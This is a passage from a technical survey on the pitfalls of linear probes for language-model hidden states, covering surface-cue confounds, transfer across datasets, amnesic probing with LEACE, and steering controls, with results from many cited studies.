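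One study tested probes on pairs of people or things that did not occur in the training data. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe identified the role almost perfectly from the full hidden state. Its accuracy was close to chance when it could use only the small part of the hidden state that other researchers had proposed for monitoring a model's thoughts. Testing only that part might have wrongly suggested that the models don't represent roles.

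Sion used a role swap to study whether a model represents the consequences of an option it doesn't choose. Gemma 4 31B read the rules of a small maze and chose between two branches, A and B. Sion tested whether a probe could identify a state on the branch the model didn't choose from hidden states recorded before the model answered.

In an early version, the probe correctly identified the state on the unchosen branch in both members of a pair 69% of the time. But only two states were possible at that depth, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one succeeded 82% of the time, so the probe's score was no evidence that it read anything about the unchosen branch.

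The revised version placed two candidate states on the unchosen branch. In one maze of each pair, the first candidate led to a reward and the second to a dead end. The other maze swapped these outcomes but kept the same chosen branch and list of candidates. The probe chose between the candidates by comparing the hidden state before the answer with the hidden states recorded where the prompt mentioned each candidate.

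A hidden state can depend only on earlier text, so Sion could control what these candidate vectors contained. When the prompt mentioned the candidates before the swapped rules, the candidates' vectors were identical in both mazes, and any success had to come from the state before the answer. The probe was right 52.1% of the time (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%), which is consistent with guessing.

When the swapped rules came earlier, accuracy rose to 70.3%, compared with 44.5% to 51.7% for controls that had the candidate vectors but not the individual maze's state before the answer. The hidden states therefore contained information about the swap. But the rules are in the prompt, so a model could encode them without looking ahead along the branch it rejects.

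Sion also tested whether the probe worked on the chosen branch. It identified the branch's first state from twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and its continuation with 75.6% accuracy. These checks make the failure on the unchosen branch more informative, since a badly built probe would probably have failed them too. But they don't show that information about the unchosen branch is absent, because it may have been weaker or in a form the probe couldn't read.

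The swap also complicates the statistics. A probe that guesses independently on each member of a pair gets both right 25% of the time, but one that always gives the two members opposite answers, choosing at random which gets which, gets both right 50% of the time. When Sion simulated the second kind of probe, a test that assumed a 25% chance rate gave a false positive every time. Sion therefore used the share of individual answers that are right, which is 50% in both cases.

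### Requests with misleading cues

*Structured but Silent* includes 220 misleading requests to AI assistants, in which the wording suggests the wrong label. Probes classify each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it would change anything in the outside world. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the assistant needs to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

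The table shows how often each method was right about all three properties. The probes read hidden states from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the text classifiers used word counts, short sequences of words and characters, or sentence embeddings.

| | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden states | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Text classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |

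The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 7–9 points on ordinary requests to 20–24 points on misleading ones, so the probes must use information that these classifiers miss. But the probes' accuracy fell by 30–34 points, which suggests that misleading wording affects them too. Some of the drop could also be because the misleading requests are harder.

The misleading requests don't reverse every cue. One language model wrote them and another checked that each contained a misleading cue, but neither step used what the text classifiers had learned. The text classifiers were still right 75% to 79% of the time on requests meant to mislead about changes to the outside world, so much of the wording must have pointed to the correct label. By comparison, the style-only classifier was wrong every time on Namjoo and colleagues' pairs with reversed style.

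The training data also reduce the risk of a topic cue. Half of the training requests come from families of eight that share a scenario, with one request for each combination of the three properties. All eight stay in the same split. Each request is written separately rather than made by a small edit to another, so differences in phrasing can remain.

### Ranking pairs and setting a threshold

A probe can rank nearly every pair correctly and still be a poor detector. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in one pair score 5 and 4, and those in another pair score 2 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs. But the harmless request that scores 4 scores higher than the harmful one that scores 2, so no single threshold separates the classes, and the AUROC over all four requests is 0.75.

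Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found this pattern with 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malicious software and the other for help analyzing it during an authorized investigation. Schwarz computed a direction for each of five models from ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts. These directions had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar data. They ranked 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs correctly, but their AUROC over all the requests in those pairs was only 0.70 to 0.86.

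With thresholds carried over from the original collections, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Even with new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on others, the error rate averaged across the two classes was 23% to 33%. A probe that does well on pairs therefore responds to the difference between the two requests, but that difference may not outweigh the effect of topic on its score.

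The requests in each pair also differ in more than one word, because language models wrote them to share only a topic and a similar form. The wording of the requested action could therefore help with the ranking. Schwarz trained new probes on the pairs in three models, and the probes recovered the distinction in all three. The hidden states of those models contained information that separated the requests, and the original probes had done poorly because their training data had not required them to use that information.

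## Transfer to new data and interventions on the model

A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on a quirk of its training data can apply the probe, unchanged, to a dataset built in a different way. If the new data lack the quirk, a probe that depended on it should fail, so transfer is evidence about what the probe detects. The researcher can also intervene on the model by removing the probe's direction from the hidden state, or adding more of it, to see whether the model's answers change. This gives evidence about whether the model uses what the probe detects.

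### When transfer counts as evidence

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives a condition for transfer from a simple case, a network that processes squares and circles in two colors. Let u_red be the mean representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue shapes. A probe trained on the red shapes points along w = u_red / |u_red|. On blue shapes, its average score is higher for squares than for circles by

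w·u_blue = α |u_blue|

where α is the cosine similarity of the two differences. If α is 1, the two colors share a single shape direction. If α is 0, the probe gives blue squares and blue circles the same average score, and if α is negative, it tends to rank them the wrong way round.

The formula holds no matter what the two differences consist of. If the squares are also larger than the circles in both colors, u_red and u_blue both include size, and a probe that relies only on size will transfer. Good transfer therefore shows only that something separates the classes in the same way in both datasets.

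Researchers can check whether a surface cue could explain a probe's transfer by putting a text-only baseline through the same test. They train the baseline on the first dataset, freeze its vocabulary and weights, and score it on the second. When Marks and Tegmark's truth probes transferred from number comparisons to translations, such a baseline scored at chance, so word cues could not explain the result. But a TF-IDF classifier transferred very well between SelfAware and KUQ, so a probe's success there is weak evidence that it detects more than surface cues.

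Some papers rely on a weaker check. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that a probe for specious descriptions of methodology transfers between subject areas with scores of at least 0.58. It argues that shared vocabulary can't be the reason, because descriptions from any two areas have at most 17.1% of their words in common. But a few shared words might be enough for the probe to transfer. The specious descriptions are also shorter than the plausible ones in every area. The paper takes this as ruling out a simple length confound, but a consistent difference in length is a cue that would transfer between areas.

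Nonsense words make a better test because familiarity with particular causes can't explain a probe's success on them. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on commonsense questions, then applied it to a dataset about made-up things. The probe was right 84.4% of the time on direct relations and 91.3% on chains of relations, compared with 50% for guessing. Word order might still explain these results if both datasets tend to mention the cause first.

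### Two ways of leaving out the answer

Kamiński and colleagues found that probes transferred most consistently between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. Probes trained on one mathematics dataset to detect missing information scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, but both datasets use the same five kinds of edit. Probes also transferred between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, where the passage lacks the answer, scoring 0.77 to 0.90 in all six models.

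The passage result is harder to attribute to traces of editing. People wrote questions for SQuAD 2.0 that the passage doesn't answer, but the classes in MuSiQue differ only in their passages. A classifier given only the question would therefore score 0.5 on MuSiQue, while probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 0.84 to 0.90 there.

Word overlap is a surface cue that could still transfer to new data, because a passage that answers a question may share more words with it than a passage that doesn't. A linear classifier trained on TF-IDF features of the combined text can't easily detect this, since it doesn't compare the question's words with the passage's. In MuSiQue, the original and replacement paragraphs are similar, which should reduce the difference in overlap. A baseline that counts shared words would measure the difference that remains.

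### From single questions to conversations

Kamiński and colleagues then applied their probes to conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. In one, the user has baked 6 trays of muffins and asks how much money selling them will raise. The user then adds that each tray holds 12, that each muffin sells for $2, and finally that a quarter of the muffins will go to charity. The task is underspecified until the last of these facts appears. The benchmark contains 423 conversations with 1,661 labelled turns.

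In three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions scored only 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers. Every task starts out underspecified and becomes answerable later, so a probe whose output rose with conversation length would rank the turns in the wrong order and score below 0.5.

The same kind of probe reached 0.77 to 0.85 in the first one or two layers. Hidden states at that depth contain little beyond the identity of nearby words, and Kamiński and colleagues think this signal comes partly from surface features.

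Probes trained on the conversations themselves did much better, but so did simpler predictors. The last column of the table compares only turns at the same position, such as the third turn of each conversation.

| Predictor | AUROC, all turns | AUROC, same turn number |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on conversations | 0.925–0.935 | 0.76–0.86 |
| TF-IDF on the user's messages | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| How far through the conversation the turn is | 0.934 | 0.70–0.88 |

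Averaged over turns two to four, the probes scored 0.79 to 0.81, no better than TF-IDF. The hidden states therefore contain the information, but these results are no evidence that the probes detect more than the words of the user's messages.

### Why transfer fails

A probe can fail to transfer for several reasons. It may have relied on a cue that the new data lack. The old and new data may also involve two properties that researchers call by the same name but the model represents separately. Or the model may represent the same property along a different direction in the new context, so the old probe no longer matches it.

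Researchers often compare probe directions to support the idea that concepts are separate. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers on different tasks usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions, such as two similar collections of trivia questions, were also the pairs where probes transferred well. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the directions for three tasks had similarities of at most 0.31 in each of five models.

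A confound can produce the same low similarity. Suppose each dataset's direction is the sum of a shared truth component c and a cue specific to that dataset, and that the cues are perpendicular to c and to each other. If each cue is k times as long as c, the cosine similarity between two datasets is

1 / (1 + k²)

With k = 2, the similarity is 0.2, even though both datasets contain the same representation of truth. Partial transfer is consistent with such a mixture. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, a direction computed from science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points in three models, despite the low similarity.

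*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that context can reverse the direction a probe finds. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After a few exchanges in which the user declared it "opposite day", the probe ranked the false answers higher. This suggests that the probe had learned to detect which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data.

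The improved probe still reversed during role-play, scoring false answers about chakras above factual ones after a conversation in which the model described their spiritual power and finally called itself a god. It continued to classify basic science questions correctly in the same conversation, so the whole space of hidden states had not rotated. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. The probe may have tracked what the character would say, or the model may have come to represent the claims as factual within the role, and the reversal alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

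Transfer also depends on the layer probed. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes point in different directions in early layers but in similar directions in late layers, at least for factual statements. The late-layer probes were less similar for arithmetic and other tasks that take several steps. A probe may therefore fail to transfer at one layer because the model hasn't yet computed the harder property there.

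Training one probe on both datasets helps separate the explanations, but a linear probe with thousands of dimensions can succeed by adding up two unrelated cues, one for each dataset. The probe is evidence for a shared concept only if it also works on a third dataset that contains neither cue. In the dialogue experiment, the direction for underspecified turns was 57° to 81° away from the space spanned by the single-question directions. This result is equally consistent with separate concepts, a change of direction, and different surface cues.

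### Information that a model doesn't use

Even a probe that transfers perfectly shows only that information is available. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy gave the classic demonstration that a model can encode information its task doesn't require in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences.

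The probes were 78% to 83% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on networks trained on mixed tenses were about as accurate. Much of the information came from word vectors that the networks were given at the start of training. With random initial vectors and ordinary training data, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. The probes' training and test sets shared none of the relevant words, so memorized words can't explain the results.

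Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe scores predict behavior across 32 language models. They trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences and compared the scores with each model's accuracy on minimal pairs. In one pair, the model should assign a higher probability to "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" than to the same sentence ending in "donates". None of three kinds of probe significantly predicted overall accuracy (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998).

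With 32 models, only a correlation above about 0.35 would have been significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. But the mismatch also appeared within models. For difficult pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the one grammatical link that should decide the answer, such as the link between "guests" and "donate". In three of four sets of pairs, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

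A probe can also be more accurate than the model's own answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the gap was more than 40 percentage points for yes-or-no answers. The model may not have used its information about causal direction when answering, or the probe may have found an easier cue.

### Removing a direction

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses information by deleting it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property and projected the hidden state onto the space perpendicular to the probe's direction w:

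h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The researchers trained a probe, removed the directions it used from the representations of the language model BERT, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Its accuracy before removal was about 94%. Because removing any directions may harm a model, they also tested BERT after removing the same number of random directions.

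| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

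Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy when it could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the drops of 0.3 and 0.4 points from random removal. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behavior doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer in another way.

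The comparison with random deletion also has to be fair. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments. For the 45 parts of speech, accuracy was 14.6% after deleting the probe directions and 4.9% after deleting random ones. The random control deleted 765 directions from a 768-dimensional space, so it erased nearly everything.

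Belrose and colleagues proved that linear probes cannot recover the information LEACE removes, and the method needed to remove only 45 directions. Accuracy was 71.0% after removing part of speech and 94.0% after removing random directions. Removing information about the 12 broader part-of-speech types lowered accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study. The better test therefore still found that BERT uses part-of-speech information, but the effect was much smaller.

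Removing equal numbers of directions can still change the hidden state by different amounts. A direction that separates two classes usually carries more variation than a random one, so removing it may do more damage regardless of what it encodes. Removing the directions of another easily decoded property would be a stricter comparison. Elazar and colleagues also warn that their probes may use any feature correlated with the label, in which case removal deletes that feature too.

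### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + s v

where s sets the strength. Here too, researchers compare the effect with that of a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models toward "unknown" and compared directions that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. When a model's wrong answer varied from one attempt to the next, steering raised the share of such questions it declined by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. For wrong answers that the model gave consistently, steering added only 2 to 5 points.

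A single random direction is an unreliable baseline. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured rate of social events in generated text by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The probe's direction had a much larger effect, but for a direction with a smaller effect, comparison with a single random one could easily mislead. Testing several random directions would show how much their effects vary.

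*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared its steering directions with three controls: random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. Steering had an average effect of 0.124, while the effects of all three controls were near zero. But none of these controls rules out a surface cue. As with selectivity, shuffling the labels breaks their link to the cue as well as to the concept.

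The direction that works best as a probe is often not the best one for steering. Suppose one number in the hidden state is the concept plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. A probe does best by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. But adding this probe's direction to the hidden state also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between class means, even though the latter was a worse probe.

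A weak steering effect is poor evidence that a model ignores what a probe detects, and a weak probe can still steer well. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a probe trained to tell left from right was only 60% accurate at telling above from below. Strengthening the probe's direction still corrected a third of a model's mistakes about above and below. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart two classes were in the hidden states and how well steering worked.

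### When a surface cue drives the answer

A hypothetical model declines any word problem with fewer than two numerals. It would be right on 180 of the 200 invented problems like the pens example. A probe trained on its hidden states to predict answerability would find the direction that encodes the numerals. Removing this direction would leave the model unable to tell the two classes apart, while removing a random one would change little. Adding it would make the model attempt problems that it had declined. The probe would pass both tests even though the model represents numerals, not answerability.

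Real models also use properties other than the one a task requires. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues changed judgments of validity by adding a plausibility direction. Steering can also act on the form of an answer instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) steered models under different ways of encoding the answers and subtracted the effect of random directions of equal length. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original encoding and about zero with the reversed one. A direction that controlled only the meaning should have worked equally well with both. The effect of steering can also depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

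Interventions become more informative when researchers combine them with crossed edits. Activation patching, which Barez and colleagues describe as another causal test for probes, copies part of a hidden state from one input to another. If w is a probe direction of length 1, copying its component from input B to input A gives

h′_A = h_A + (w·h_B − w·h_A) w

Suppose problem A has "3 boxes" and "4 pens each". If problem B has "three boxes" instead, it has one digit fewer but the same answer. Both problems are answerable, so if the model declines A after the intervention, it must be responding to the digits or to another difference in wording that the direction carries. If B keeps both digits but changes "4 pens each" to "4 labels each", the model should decline only if the direction carries more than the number of digits. A direction that mixes digits with answerability could change the model's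 decision in both cases.
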